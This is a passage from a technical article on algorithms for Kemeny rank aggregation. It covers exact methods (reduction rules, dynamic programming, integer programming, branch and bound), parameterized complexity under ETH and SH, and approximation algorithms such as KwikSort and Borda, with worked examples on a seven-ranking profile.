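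The program then looks for blocks again, and this time the fixed pairs override the majorities. Phung and Hamel measured the effect on random profiles of 500 alternatives and ten agents, drawn from the Mallows model. Its parameter φ is near 0 when agents nearly always agree with the true ranking and 1 when they rank at random. At φ = 0.9 an agent orders two neighbouring alternatives correctly about 53 percent of the time. Each row of the table gives the average size of the largest remaining block over 100 profiles.

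| φ | Condorcet splitting alone | With the pair test | With equalities too | With small subproblems too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 27 | 16 | 12 | 11 |
| 0.80 | 58 | 29 | 20 | 17 |
| 0.85 | 206 | 58 | 39 | 30 |
| 0.90 | 484 | 272 | 155 | 100 |
| 0.95 | 500 | 499 | 498 | 496 |

In the last row (φ = 0.95), the rules fixed the order of about 95 percent of all pairs, yet nearly all 500 alternatives stayed in a single block. Presumably most of the fixed pairs are far apart in the list, and an unbroken chain of neighbours whose order is undecided keeps the block from splitting.

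The rules are also weaker when there are few agents. In *Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem* (Phung and Hamel, 2026), the test profiles have 50 alternatives and φ = 0.9. With 20 agents, the largest block left by the rules had 10 alternatives on average. With 10 agents it had 21, and with five agents it had 45.

### Small blocks: building up from subsets

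For a block of up to about 20 alternatives, the simplest exact method is a *dynamic program*, which solves small subproblems, stores the answers and reuses them. If a set S of alternatives fills the top places, the order within S does not affect the number of disagreements over pairs with one member in S and one below it. The program therefore only needs to store, for each set S, the best order of its members and the number of disagreements that order has with the input rankings.

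To find that order, the program tries each member v in last place. Every agent who ranks v above some other member u then disagrees with the output on that pair, so

best(S) = the smallest value, over v in S, of best(S without v) + the sum of w(v,u) over the other members u.

A single alternative costs 0. The rest of the table for A, B and C is:

| Set | Cost for each choice of last place | Best order and cost |
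|---|---|---|
| A, B | B last: 2; A last: 5 | A B, 2 |
| B, C | C last: 2; B last: 5 | B C, 2 |
| A, C | A last: 3; C last: 4 | C A, 3 |
| A, B, C | A last: 2 + 5 + 3 = 10; B last: 3 + 2 + 5 = 10; C last: 2 + 4 + 2 = 8 | A B C, 8 |

Adding D at the bottom costs 2 more, for the two agents who rank D above A, and the total is the familiar 10.

The table has one entry for each of the 2ⁿ subsets of the n alternatives. For 20 alternatives, that is about a million entries, compared with 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible rankings. But each additional alternative doubles the table, and at 40 alternatives it would have about a trillion entries and fill several terabytes. Memory usually runs out before the running time becomes impractical. A variant that recomputes the subproblems instead of storing them needs very little memory but takes roughly 4ⁿ steps.

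Betzler and colleagues ran the dynamic program on Formula 1 seasons, with the races as agents and up to 28 drivers as alternatives. On a 2010 desktop computer it failed to finish the two largest seasons in five minutes. After the reduction rules, the only hard season was 1983, and the program solved its remaining block of 19 drivers in under a minute. (In 2008 the points system made Lewis Hamilton champion by one point, while Felipe Massa was the Condorcet winner and so comes first in every Kemeny ranking.)

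A quantum computer could in principle do better than 2ⁿ. *Faster Quantum Algorithms for TSP and More* (Miyamoto, 2026) gives a method that solves the feedback arc set problem in about 1.71ⁿ steps, down from 1.73ⁿ. For 40 alternatives, that is about two billion steps instead of a trillion, ignoring smaller factors. However, the method requires a very large memory that the quantum computer can read at many addresses at once.

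### Larger blocks: an integer program

An *integer program* asks for whole numbers that minimise a weighted sum while satisfying a list of linear conditions. General-purpose solvers for such programs have had decades of work put into them, so it pays to write Kemeny's problem in this form. For every two alternatives x and y, let c(x,y) be 1 if the output puts x above y and 0 if it does not. Then:

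- Minimise the sum, over all pairs, of c(x,y)·w(y,x) + c(y,x)·w(x,y).
- For every pair, c(x,y) + c(y,x) = 1.
- For every three alternatives x, y and z, in either direction round the loop, c(x,y) + c(y,z) + c(z,x) ≥ 1.

The last condition ensures that the numbers describe a ranking. It requires at least one of the three steps around a loop to hold in each direction. A step that holds in one direction fails in the other, so x above y, y above z and z above x can never all hold. Loops of four or more need no conditions of their own, because when every pair has an order, any longer loop includes three items that form a loop themselves.

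For A, B and C the quantity to minimise is

2·c(A,B) + 5·c(B,A) + 2·c(B,C) + 5·c(C,B) + 3·c(C,A) + 4·c(A,C).

Without the loop conditions, the program would follow all three majorities, with a total of 7 disagreements. The conditions forbid that, and the change that adds the fewest disagreements is to put A above C, which gives 8.

Each pair that the reduction rules fix adds a condition, such as c(x,y) = 1. These conditions are especially useful because the program is large. A block of 100 alternatives needs 323,400 loop conditions and a block of 1,000 needs about 332 million, so writing the program down can take longer than solving it.

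Solvers first let the numbers take any value between 0 and 1, not just whole values. This *linear relaxation* is solvable in polynomial time. Its optimal value can't exceed the Kemeny score, since every ranking is still allowed. If the solution consists of whole numbers, as it does for A, B and C, it is a Kemeny ranking.

The relaxation's optimum need not be a ranking. Take six alternatives, a₁, a₂, a₃, b₁, b₂ and b₃. Let each a beat the b with the same number, let each b beat the two a's with other numbers, and let all other pairs tie. This majority graph has nine arrows, and McGarvey's construction can give them equal margins. Every ranking contradicts at least two arrows, because a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂ form a loop, as do the matching alternatives for 1 and 3 and for 2 and 3, and no arrow is in all three loops. But the relaxation can set c(aᵢ,bᵢ) to 1/2 for each i, follow the other six arrows completely,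 and split every tied pair in half. This satisfies all the loop conditions and contradicts a total of only one and a half arrows.

### Branch and bound

When the relaxation returns fractions, the solver can use *branch and bound* to search without checking every ranking. It picks a pair x and y with a fractional value and branches into two problems, one with x above y and one with y above x. For each it computes a lower bound on the score, for example by solving the relaxation again. If the bound is no lower than the score of the best ranking found so far, the solver drops that branch. In the example with six alternatives, the solver does not need to branch. The relaxation gives a lower bound of one and a half contradicted arrows, and the true number must be whole, so it is at least two. Any ranking that contradicts only two is therefore optimal.

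The search can also branch on places instead of pairs, which is short enough to do by hand on the full seven-ranking profile. It starts with the ranking A B C D, which scores 10. For each choice of first place, it adds the margins that the choice already contradicts to 9, the fixed part of the score.

| First place | Majorities already contradicted | Lowest possible score |
|---|---|---|
| A | C over A (margin 1) | 10 |
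| B | A over B (3) | 12 |
| C | B over C (3) | 12 |
| D | A, B and C over D (3 + 7 + 7) | 26 |

No branch can produce a score below 10, so A B C D is a Kemeny ranking. Proving this required checking four partial rankings instead of all 24 full ones. Rankings that start with B, C or D all score more than 10, so none of them is tied for best.

With a weak bound, the solver still has to search most of the tree, and the running time is exponential again. The bound in this table ignores loops among the unplaced alternatives. The relaxation takes them into account but requires a much larger calculation for each branch. Solvers also add *cuts*, extra conditions that every true ranking satisfies but the current fractional solution does not. In the six-alternative example, "at least two of these nine arrows are contradicted" would be a cut.

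A search that stops early still returns its best ranking and a lower bound on the Kemeny score, so the user knows that a better ranking could lower the score by at most the difference between the two. Phung and Hamel's 2026 paper gives a similar guarantee without a search. If a ranking respects the fixed pairs and solves the small blocks exactly, its score exceeds the Kemeny score by at most the total margin of the majorities it contradicts among the unfixed pairs of the large blocks.

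### What sizes are feasible

Phung and Hamel (2025) tested the whole procedure on a laptop with Gurobi, a commercial solver, and a limit of 300 seconds per profile. They drew 2,400 random profiles of 100 alternatives, with 5 to 20 agents and φ between 0.75 and 0.98. All finished in time except four with five agents and φ = 0.98, where the rankings are close to random.

Phung and Hamel also tested about 5,300 profiles from PrefLib, a public collection of real preference data, choosing those that had at least 20 alternatives and that Condorcet splitting did not already solve. Again all but four finished. The group with the longest lists had between 321 and 1,080 alternatives and about 15 agents on average, and even its noisiest profiles took only three and a half seconds on average. However, the average length in that group was 356, so lists near a thousand were rare. They also estimated φ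 for the real profiles and found that most of the long ones lie roughly between 0.8 and 0.95, where their rules help most, so the success depends on this kind of data as well as on the method.

Rankings with ties need a different distance and a different solver. *Kemeny median rankings with ties under constraints on the buckets* (2026) uses 83 problems with ties for which an exact procedure found a provably optimal score within 600 seconds, including one with 229 universities and another with 240 cities. The 83 were chosen because the procedure succeeded on them, so they show that it can solve some problems that large, but not how often it fails.

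The number of candidates alone is a poor guide to how hard a Kemeny ranking is to compute. Betzler and colleagues applied their rules to a ranking of 1,349 mathematicians by number of hits on four search engines. The rules found the top 31 and the bottom 31 but left the 1,287 in between unresolved. Ranking the 103 richest people in the world took milliseconds.

### Parameters: when the difficulty is in one number

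The theory of *fixed-parameter algorithms* is meant to explain why some long inputs are easy to solve. A *parameter* is a number that measures some feature of the input other than its length. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some algorithm solves it in time at most f(p) times a polynomial in the input's length, where p is the parameter and f may grow arbitrarily fast. Any exponential growth in the running time then depends only on p, so long inputs can be solved quickly when p is small.

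The dynamic program makes computing a Kemeny ranking fixed-parameter tractable in the number of alternatives. The problem is not fixed-parameter tractable in the number of agents unless P equals NP, because it is already NP-hard for three agents. If an algorithm ran in time f(k) times a polynomial in the input size for k agents, it would solve the three-agent case in polynomial time, since f(3) is a constant.

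Disagreement is more promising to measure. Two natural measures are the average distance between two agents' rankings and the average distance from the Kemeny ranking to the agents' rankings. The second, usually called OPT, is the Kemeny score divided by k. In the seven-ranking profile, the two averages are 2 and 10/7. By the triangle inequality, they are within a constant factor of each other, so it makes little difference which one an algorithm uses.

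The largest gap between any alternative's highest and lowest place works as a parameter, but the average gap over all alternatives does not. Betzler and colleagues report that the problem stays NP-hard when that average is two. Adding many alternatives on which everyone agrees lowers the average without making the contested part any easier. Adding them does not reduce the distance between two rankings, which is a total over pairs.

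Betzler and colleagues proved that the reduction rules leave fewer than 11d alternatives, where d is the average number of pairs that two agents rank differently. If d is 20, at most 219 alternatives remain, however long the original rankings were. The previous bound was about 65,000.

Karpinski and Schudy (2010), in *Faster Algorithms for Feedback Arc Set Tournament, Kemeny Rank Aggregation and Betweenness Tournament*, found an algorithm whose running time is 2^O(√OPT) plus a polynomial in the length of the input. Earlier algorithms had OPT itself in the exponent. If OPT is 100, the square root turns 100 into 10, apart from constant factors. The algorithm is the dynamic program over subsets, with almost all of the subsets left out:

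1. Sort the alternatives by Borda points. The result is known to cost at most five times as much as a Kemeny ranking.
2. For each alternative, compute a window of places around its Borda place that must contain its place in every Kemeny ranking.
3. Run the dynamic program only on subsets that fit the windows.

The windows exist because any two good rankings are close to each other. Suppose two rankings are at distance D, and draw a line after the same number of places in each. Some alternatives may be above the line in one ranking and below it in the other. The same number cross in each direction, since both rankings have the same number of places above the line. Each alternative that moves down swaps order with each one that moves up, so the square of the number crossing in each direction is at most D. At most √D alternatives therefore cross each way, and the cost of putting a given alternative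 at the line differs between the two rankings by at most 2√D.

For most alternatives, this cost forms a V-shaped curve when plotted against place, because moving an alternative away from where nearly everyone agrees it belongs contradicts more and more agents. A Kemeny ranking puts each alternative at the bottom of its curve. The curves for the Kemeny and Borda rankings differ by only about √OPT, so their lowest points are also only about √OPT places apart. The window extends 4√(2C) + 2b places in each direction, where C is the average distance from the Borda ranking to the agents and b is the part of C that comes from pairs containing the alternative. Few alternatives have a large b, since the b's add up to 2C. So at any point in the list only about √OPT alternatives are undecided, and the dynamic program has to consider only their subsets.

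This algorithm shows how the difficulty grows, but it is disappointing as a practical method. If C is 20, every window reaches at least 25 places up and down, so in the middle of a long list at least 51 alternatives are undecided at once, and 2⁵¹ subsets are far too many. The algorithm as stated beats the plain dynamic program only when the lists are long and the agents nearly unanimous, and the reduction rules tend to solve those profiles anyway.

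In *Ranking and Drawing in Subexponential Time*, Fernau, Fomin and colleagues found a slightly slower algorithm of the same kind, then used a smaller parameter. Most of a Kemeny score is usually fixed, as are 9 of the 10 points in the seven-ranking profile, so their parameter t is only the excess over the fixed part. Apart from polynomial factors, they can solve the problem in 2^O(√t log t) time when the number of agents is odd and 2^O(t log t) time when it is even.

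Ties cause this, and they can occur only with an even number of agents. Without ties, a badly misplaced alternative contradicts many majorities, so a small t determines most positions. When most pairs tie, the profile can encode an arbitrary graph, and a small t constrains the positions much less.

### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Both papers also argued that no algorithm could do much better, assuming the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH). ETH is the hypothesis that 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above 0. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies a logical formula whose clauses have at most three parts each.

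Karpinski and Schudy's lower bound starts from vertex cover. 3-SAT reduces to vertex cover, so a fast enough algorithm for vertex cover would solve 3-SAT faster than ETH allows. Karp's construction turns a graph with v vertices into a feedback arc set problem with 2v alternatives. The average distance OPT is at most the number of pairs of alternatives, which is less than 2v², so √OPT is less than 1.5v. An algorithm that takes 2^o(√OPT) steps, meaning its exponent grows more slowly than √OPT, would therefore solve vertex cover in 2^o(v) steps, contradicting ETH. Karpinski and Schudy state the result for tournaments with weighted arrows, and McGarvey's construction extends it to rankings.

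Fernau and colleagues used the four-agent construction of Dwork and colleagues in the same way. In that construction, the excess t is twice the size of the smallest cover, so it is at most 2v, and a 2^o(t)-step algorithm for even numbers of agents would also contradict ETH. This result made the difference between odd and even numbers of agents look permanent.

In October 2026 OpenAI's AI, and then Anthropic's, refuted the hypothesis. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity, the new algorithm solves 3-SAT in about 2^O(n log log n / √log n) steps. The exponent grows only slightly more slowly than n. With a million variables, logarithms to base 2 and the hidden constant set to 1, it is still 97 percent of n.

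The two lower bounds have lost their support, though they may still be true. The new algorithm does not give a faster way to compute Kemeny rankings. The reductions behind the lower bounds translate 3-SAT into Kemeny's problem, and using the new algorithm would require a compact translation in the opposite direction. The obvious one has a variable for each pair of alternatives, as in the integer program, whose loop conditions are already clauses with three parts. But n alternatives have n(n−1)/2 pairs, and an exponent only slightly below n² is much worse than the dynamic program's n. Writing each alternative's place in binary still takes about n log n variables, which is too many for the algorithm's small saving to offset. Fortnow gives the same reason why the new algorithm does not speed up the travelling salesman problem, whose best algorithm also takes roughly 2ⁿ steps.

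*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing ETH with the *Satisfiability Hypothesis* (SH), an older and weaker conjecture that Stearns and Hunt published in 1990. SH is the conjecture that, for any fixed ε > 0, no algorithm decides whether a logical formula of length L is satisfiable in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps. The new algorithm does not contradict SH, because n log log n / √log n eventually exceeds n^(1−ε) for every such ε. Brunner and colleagues prove that SH is equivalent to the same statement for 3-SAT with the number of variables in place of L, and they give a rule for converting old results. If a polynomial-time reduction turns a 3-SAT formula with s variables and clauses into a problem whose parameter p is at most about s^b, then SH rules out algorithms for that problem with an exponent of p^(1/b − ε).

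For Kemeny's problem, OPT grows like s², so b is 2, and for even numbers of agents t grows like s, so b is 1. Applying the rule to the two chains of reductions gives:

| Parameter | Ruled out under ETH (now refuted) | Ruled out under SH |
|---|---|---|
| OPT, any number of agents | 2^o(√OPT) | 2^O(OPT^(1/2 − ε)) |
| t, even number of agents | 2^o(t) | 2^O(t^(1 − ε)) |

The loss is small. SH does not rule out an algorithm with an exponent like √OPT / log OPT, so we can no longer say that Karpinski and Schudy's exponent is the best possible, only that it is close. The contrast between odd and even numbers of agents survives, because an exponent near √t and an exponent near t differ by far more than the ε lost under SH. All of this depends on SH, which is unproved and which a better 3-SAT algorithm could still refute.

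Kemeny's problem is NP-hard for three or more agents whether or not ETH holds, so a 3-SAT algorithm that is still far from polynomial does not affect this result.

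## Fast methods with a guaranteed error bound

Exact methods can fail on long lists when the agents disagree a lot. A program can then accept a ranking whose score is provably close to the lowest possible. An *approximation algorithm* runs in polynomial time, and its *approximation ratio* is the largest multiple of the Kemeny score that its ranking's score can reach on any input. The seven-ranking profile has a Kemeny score of 10, so a ratio of 2 allows scores up to 20.

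### Copying one agent's ranking

The simplest method picks an agent at random and outputs that agent's ranking, without reading any of the others. On the seven-ranking profile, the output is A B C D with probability 3/7 (score 10), B C D A with probability 2/7 (score 15), or C A B D with probability 2/7 (score 12), so the expected score is 12.

The guarantee comes from the triangle inequality, since the distance between two agents' rankings is at most the sum of their distances to a Kemeny ranking. If the agents' distances to that ranking are d₁ to d_k, their sum is the Kemeny score K. When the output is agent j's ranking, its distance to each other agent i's ranking is at most dᵢ + dⱼ, and its distance to agent j's ranking is 0. Averaging over all choices of j gives an expected score of at most (2 − 2/k)K. Ailon (2006) points out in the dissertation *Studies in Algorithms*, which includes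 joint work with Moses Charikar and Alantha Newman, that the same argument gives a ratio of 2 for any problem of finding a median under a distance.

The best of the k inputs scores no more than their average, so trying all of them guarantees the ratio that picking one at random achieves in expectation. *A note on generalized rank aggregation* (2009) gives a greedy method that achieves 2 − 2/k even when each agent submits a set of acceptable rankings, from which the method may choose one.

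A method that returns one of the n agents' rankings cannot guarantee a ratio below 2 − 2/n. Suppose ten agents rank twenty alternatives in the same order, except that agent 1 swaps the top two, agent 2 swaps the next two, and so on. The common order scores 10, because each agent disagrees with it on one pair. Any agent's ranking differs from each of the other nine on two pairs, so it scores 18, which is 2 − 2/10 times as much.

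### Matching alternatives to places

The footrule is easy to minimise, and its best ranking is also a reasonable one under the Kendall tau distance. The link is an inequality that Persi Diaconis and Ronald Graham proved in 1977. If K is the Kendall tau distance between two rankings and F is their footrule distance, then

K ≤ F ≤ 2K.

The right-hand inequality holds because K swaps of neighbours turn one ranking into the other. Each swap moves two alternatives by one place each, so it changes the footrule distance by at most 2, and the total distance is at most 2K.

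To prove the left-hand half, we assign each pair that the two rankings order differently to one of its two alternatives. Suppose the first ranking puts a above b and the second puts b above a. If a's new place is at or below b's old place, a has moved down to or past that place, and we assign the pair to a. Otherwise a's new place lies between b's new and old places, so b has moved up past it, and we assign the pair to b. An alternative that moves m places reaches or passes at most m places, so we assign it at most m pairs. The number of pairs ordered differently is therefore at most the total number of places moved.

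Let f be the ranking with the smallest footrule total and r a Kemeny ranking. The Kemeny score of f is at most its footrule total. That total is at most the footrule total of r, which is at most twice the Kemeny score of r. So, as Dwork and colleagues observed, the Kemeny score of f is at most twice the minimum.

To find f, a program computes the cost of putting each alternative in each place. For A in first place, the cost is 0 for the three agents who put it there, 3 each for the two who put it fourth, and 1 each for the two who put it second, a total of 8. The whole table for the seven rankings is:

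| | 1st place | 2nd place | 3rd place | 4th place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 7 | 10 | 13 |
| B | 7 | 4 | 7 | 14 |
| C | 8 | 5 | 6 | 13 |
| D | 19 | 12 | 5 | 2 |

A, B and C all have their lowest entry in second place, so the program can't give each alternative its best place. It has to choose one entry from each row and each column so that the total is as small as possible, which is called a *minimum-cost matching*. Standard algorithms find one in about n^2.5 steps. Here the answer is A B C D, with a total of 8 + 4 + 6 + 2 = 20 and a Kemeny score of 10.

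The footrule does less well on the earlier example, where three agents have the rankings B A C D, C A D B and D A B C. Its outputs score 8 or 9, while the Kemeny score is 7.

### Sorting with random pivots

KwikSort, the method of Ailon, Charikar and Newman, is the textbook sorting algorithm Quicksort applied to majorities:

1. Pick a random alternative as the *pivot*.
2. Put every alternative that beats the pivot above it, and every other alternative below it.
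3. Repeat the procedure separately on the group above and the group below.

In the seven-ranking profile, D loses to everyone, so it always ends up last. The order of the other three depends on which of them is the first pivot:

| First pivot among A, B and C | Output | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | C A B D | 12 |
| B | A B C D | 10 |
| C | B C A D | 12 |

Each case has probability 1/3, so the expected score is 34/3, or about 11.3.

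The method places each alternative in a group above or below the pivot, according to which of the two the majority prefers. It can order a pair against its majority only if a third alternative is the pivot and the three form a majority cycle. For example, suppose majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If A is the pivot, C goes above it and B below it, so C ends up above B although a majority prefers B to C.

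Ailon's proof assigns the disagreement over such a pair to the cycle. Suppose all three members of a cycle are still in the same group when one of them becomes the pivot. Each was equally likely to be chosen, and the method contradicts the majority between the other two, so it contradicts each of the three majorities with probability 1/3. The average disagreement assigned to the cycle is a third of the sum of its three majority counts.

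In any cycle, the three majority counts add up to at most 2k, as Condorcet's paradox showed, which leaves at least k for the minority counts. So contradicting the majority on these pairs adds, on average, at most twice as much to the score as following it would have. Every other pair adds only its minority count, which no ranking can avoid. The expected score is therefore at most twice the fixed part of the Kemeny score, which gives a ratio of 2.

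In the example, the cycle's majority counts are 5, 5 and 4, so the pair ranked against its majority adds (5 + 5 + 4)/3 = 14/3 disagreements on average. Each pair in the cycle follows its majority with probability 2/3, which adds another (2/3)(2 + 2 + 3) = 14/3 on average. The pair A and D adds 2, and the total is again 34/3.

KwikSort compares far fewer pairs than a full table of pairwise counts requires. For 1,000 alternatives without cycles, it compares about 11,000 of the 499,500 pairs on average.

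### Keeping the better of two rankings

KwikSort and a random input ranking both have a ratio of 2, but they do badly on different profiles. If nearly all agents agree on a pair that is in no cycle, KwikSort follows them, whereas a random input ranking has almost twice the expected cost on that pair. In cycles the random input does better. The table gives the two extreme cases, with the best possible cost set to 1:

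| Part of the profile | KwikSort | Random input |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly unanimous pair, no cycle | 1 | almost 2 |
| Cycle with majorities near 1/2, 3/4 and 3/4 | 2 | 5/4 |

Suppose a program runs KwikSort with probability 3/7 and copies a random agent's ranking with probability 4/7. Its expected score is 11/7 in both rows, and Ailon proves that no other case is worse. Running both methods and keeping the ranking with the lower score does at least as well, so it has a ratio of 11/7, or about 1.57. On the seven-ranking profile, the expected score falls to 226/21, or about 10.8.

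With three rankings, any disagreement over a pair is split 2 to 1, which excludes the bad cycle in the table. The same argument with weights of 2/5 and 3/5 then gives a ratio of 6/5, so two very simple methods together achieve an expected score at most 20 percent above the best possible.

### Rounding the linear relaxation

The linear relaxation of the integer program gives each pair a number c(x,y) between 0 and 1, which we can read as the degree to which x should be above y. *Rounding* means turning these fractions into a ranking. Rounding each one to the nearest whole number can fail to give a ranking, because every majority in a cycle can have the value 2/3, and the rounded values then form the same cycle.

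Ailon's method instead rounds the relaxation using pivots. It picks a random pivot p, independently places each other alternative x above p with probability c(x,p), then repeats the procedure on the groups above and below p. If the relaxation gives a pair the value 1/2 and one of the two is the pivot, both orders are equally likely.

For a pair that includes the pivot, the expected disagreement with the input rankings equals the relaxation's value for that pair. The method can exceed the relaxation's value only on pairs that end up on opposite sides of a third alternative. Ailon bounds this excess for every set of three alternatives, which gives a ratio of 2. Keeping the better of this ranking and a random input ranking improves the ratio to 4/3; the proof gives the two rankings weights of 2/3 and 1/3. On the seven-ranking profile, the relaxation already returns the whole-number solution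 for A B C D, so rounding changes nothing and the score is 10.

The proof relies on the weights coming from rankings. In any tournament, giving 2/3 to every arrow satisfies the loop conditions and contradicts only a third of the total weight, but in some tournaments every ranking contradicts almost half of the arrows. So a proof that compares a ranking with the relaxation cannot give a ratio below 3/2 for all tournaments.

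This method has limited practical use. Solving the relaxation takes most of the computation, and a program that can solve it can often then find an exact Kemeny ranking by branch and bound.

### Choosing the pivot without randomness

*Deterministic Pivoting Algorithms for Constrained Ranking and Clustering Problems*, by van Zuylen and Williamson, also gives a deterministic way to choose good pivots. For each possible pivot, the algorithm finds the pairs that the pivot would put in the wrong order and divides the sum of their majority counts by the sum of their minority counts. It then chooses the pivot with the lowest quotient.

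At least one pivot always has a quotient of 2 or less. If we add up these lists over all possible pivots, every majority cycle of three contributes each of its three majorities once. In each cycle the majority counts total at most twice the minority counts, so the same is true of the overall sums. This would be impossible if every pivot had a quotient above 2.

In the seven-ranking profile, choosing D as the pivot contradicts no majority, so the program picks D first and places it last. Among the others, choosing A would contradict the majority preference for B over C, and choosing C would contradict the one for A over B, each with a quotient of 5/2. Choosing B would contradict only the preference for C over A, with a quotient of 4/3. The program therefore picks B and outputs A B C D. *Parameterized Aspects of Distinct Kemeny Rank Aggregation* (2023) gives 8/5 as van Zuylen and Williamson's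 ratio for rankings, slightly above KwikSort's 11/7 with a random input ranking. The deterministic choice also takes longer, because the program has to examine about n³ triples before choosing even the first pivot.

The method in *Improved Combinatorial Approximation for Feedback Arc Set and Rank Aggregation* (Ostovari and Zarei, 2026) picks a random pivot, as KwikSort does, but also randomises some placements. If at least two thirds of agents agree on the order of x and the pivot, the method uses that order. Otherwise, it places x above the pivot with probability 3s − 1, where s is the share of agents who prefer x to the pivot. Its approximation ratio is 5/3, compared with 2 for KwikSort alone, and it is just as fast.

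In the seven-ranking profile, only the 4-to-3 majority for C over A is below two thirds. When A or C is the pivot, the method puts C above A with probability 3 × 4/7 − 1 = 5/7. With probability 2/7 it puts A above C instead, which breaks the cycle at its weakest arrow and gives A B C D. The expected score is 230/21, or about 10.95.

KwikSort together with a random input still has the better proven ratio. Ostovari and Zarei conjecture that their method together with a random input has a ratio of 1.45. They checked the required inequality by computer on a fine grid of values, which supports the conjecture but does not prove it for the values in between.

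### Sorting by points or by wins

The Borda count was not designed to approximate anything, but Coppersmith, Fleischer and Rudra, in *Ordering by weighted number of wins gives a good ranking*, prove that its score is at most five times the Kemeny score. Borda sorts the alternatives by the average place that the agents give them, and the proof compares each alternative's place in a ranking with that average:

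1. If an agent puts an alternative m places away from its place in a ranking r, that agent disagrees with r on at least m pairs that include the alternative. Every pair includes two alternatives, so the differences between r's places and the average places add up to at most 2K(r)/k, where K(r) is the Kemeny score of r.
2. Sorting by average place makes this sum as small as possible. It is therefore at most 2K/k for Borda's ranking as well as for the Kemeny ranking, where K is the Kemeny score.
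3. The places in the two rankings therefore differ by at most 4K/k in total. By the Diaconis–Graham inequality, the rankings disagree on at most 4K/k pairs.
4. Reversing one pair changes the score by at most k, so Borda's score is at most K + 4K = 5K.

On the seven-ranking profile, Borda scores 12 or 13, depending on how it breaks the tie between A and C.

Coppersmith and colleagues also construct tournaments on which the ratio comes arbitrarily close to 5. But every arrow in these tournaments has full weight, which would require the agents to be unanimous on every pair, and unanimous rankings cannot form a cycle. The worst ratio for profiles of rankings may therefore be lower.

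In the worst case, the Borda ranking's score is at least 2 times the Kemeny ranking's, or arbitrarily close to it. Suppose ten agents rank A and 100 other alternatives. They all put the others in the same order, but nine put A first and one puts it last. The Kemeny ranking puts A first and scores 100, the number of pairwise disagreements with the agents. A's average place is 11, so Borda puts it eleventh, below ten alternatives that nine of the ten agents consider worse, and scores 180. The ratio approaches 2 as the numbers of agents and alternatives grow, with still only one agent putting A last.

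Copeland's rule sorts candidates by their number of majority wins and always puts a Condorcet winner first. According to Phung and Hamel, it has an approximation ratio of 4 for rankings. On the seven-ranking profile, A, B and C tie, so the score ranges from 10 to 15 depending on how the tie is broken.

Phung and Hamel also extend both methods to problems in which some pairs have a fixed order. For example, a depot might require every plan that keeps the fire exit clear to rank above every plan that blocks it. Some of their fast methods may violate such conditions. Two others first solve a linear relaxation that includes the conditions, then sort without violating any. These have ratios of 4 and 8, measured against the best ranking that satisfies the conditions.

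### Getting arbitrarily close

All the ratios so far are fixed numbers. A *polynomial-time approximation scheme* lets the user choose any error ε above 0 and achieves a ratio of 1 + ε, in time polynomial in n for each fixed ε. Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy (2007) found one for Kemeny's problem in *How to Rank with Few Errors*.

Their scheme uses an older sampling method by Alan Frieze and Ravi Kannan, which finds a ranking whose average distance to the agents is at most βn² above the best possible, for any chosen β. If the agents disagree on a large share of all pairs, the best average distance is itself proportional to n², so this error is relatively small. If they mostly agree, the best distance may be much smaller than βn², and the sampling method is useless on the whole list. The scheme therefore splits the list into shorter stretches:

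1. Start with a ranking that has a constant ratio, such as Borda's.
2. Move single alternatives to better places until no such move lowers the score.
3. Order the whole list with the sampling method.
4. Also cut the list at a random point in its middle third, and apply steps 3 and 4 to each part separately.
5. For each stretch, keep whichever of the two results has the lower score.

Cutting the list fixes every alternative in the upper part above every one in the lower part, which may be wrong. But when the agents mostly agree, the starting ranking is close to a Kemeny ranking, so few alternatives are on the wrong side of a random cut. Step 2 limits the error they cause. Suppose x is in place 500 but is first in the Kemeny ranking. Moving x to the top does not improve the current ranking, and moving it down to place 500 does not improve the Kemeny ranking. The majorities between x and the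 alternatives it would pass must therefore nearly balance, so x's position matters little.

The difficulty is the size of β. The proof requires

β = ε³ · 9^(−(1/ε) · log(1/ε²)), with the logarithm to base 3/2,

and the sampling method takes about n/β⁴ + 2^O(1/β²) steps. For ε = 1/10, β is roughly 10⁻¹¹¹. The running time is therefore *doubly exponential* in 1/ε, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially.

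A β this small also defeats the purpose of sampling. Average distances change in steps of 1/k. For any list that a computer could store, an error of 10⁻¹¹¹ · n² is less than one step, so the sampling method would have to return an exact Kemeny ranking. Even with ε = 1/2, β is about 4 × 10⁻⁸, and the method would still have to return an exact ranking for seven agents and up to about 1,900 alternatives.

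The scheme still matters in theory. Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy note that achieving an approximation ratio below about 1.36 is NP-hard for feedback arc sets in arbitrary graphs. Their result shows that this limit does not apply to rankings.

### Streaming and parallel versions

A table of all pairs needs about n² memory, too much for very long lists. *An Efficient Semi-Streaming PTAS for Tournament Feedback Arc Set with Few Passes* (Baweja, Jia and Woodruff, 2021) gives an approximation scheme that reads the arrows of a tournament one after another, in p passes, and stores only about n^(1+1/p) numbers, ignoring smaller factors. With a million alternatives and two passes, that is about a billion numbers instead of a trillion. The running time is exponential in a power of 1/ε, much better than doubly exponential. The scheme counts contradicted arrows and ignores margins, so for a profile it approximates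 Slater's rule.

Carmel, Das and Nguyen (2026), in *A Scalable and Unified Framework to Weighted Rank Aggregation*, consider rankings that are each too long for one machine to store. The machines work in parallel and exchange data only between rounds, and the aim is to use a fixed number of rounds however long the rankings are. Nobody knows how to compute the footrule's matching in a fixed number of rounds with so little memory per machine.

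Carmel and colleagues start from the random input ranking. If every input ranking has a total distance nearly twice the optimum, the triangle inequality must be almost an equality, so the inputs lie in nearly opposite directions from the best ranking. They prove that the best compromise between some three or five of the inputs is then close to the best ranking for everyone. The earlier example with ten agents and one swap each is the ideal case, since the majorities of any three of those rankings restore the common order.

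The method has an approximation ratio of about 1.75 for the footrule and about 1.9 for a version of the Kendall tau distance that gives more weight to disagreements about important alternatives. A single machine with enough memory could minimise the footrule exactly, so the 1.75 ratio results from splitting the work across machines.

### What a ratio tells a user

An approximation ratio holds for every profile, including one that somebody has designed to make the method fail. It does not predict how the method will do on ordinary profiles, and a method with a worse ratio can easily give a better ranking. The seven-ranking profile already mixes up the order:

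| Method | Ratio | Score on the seven-ranking profile |
|---|---|---|
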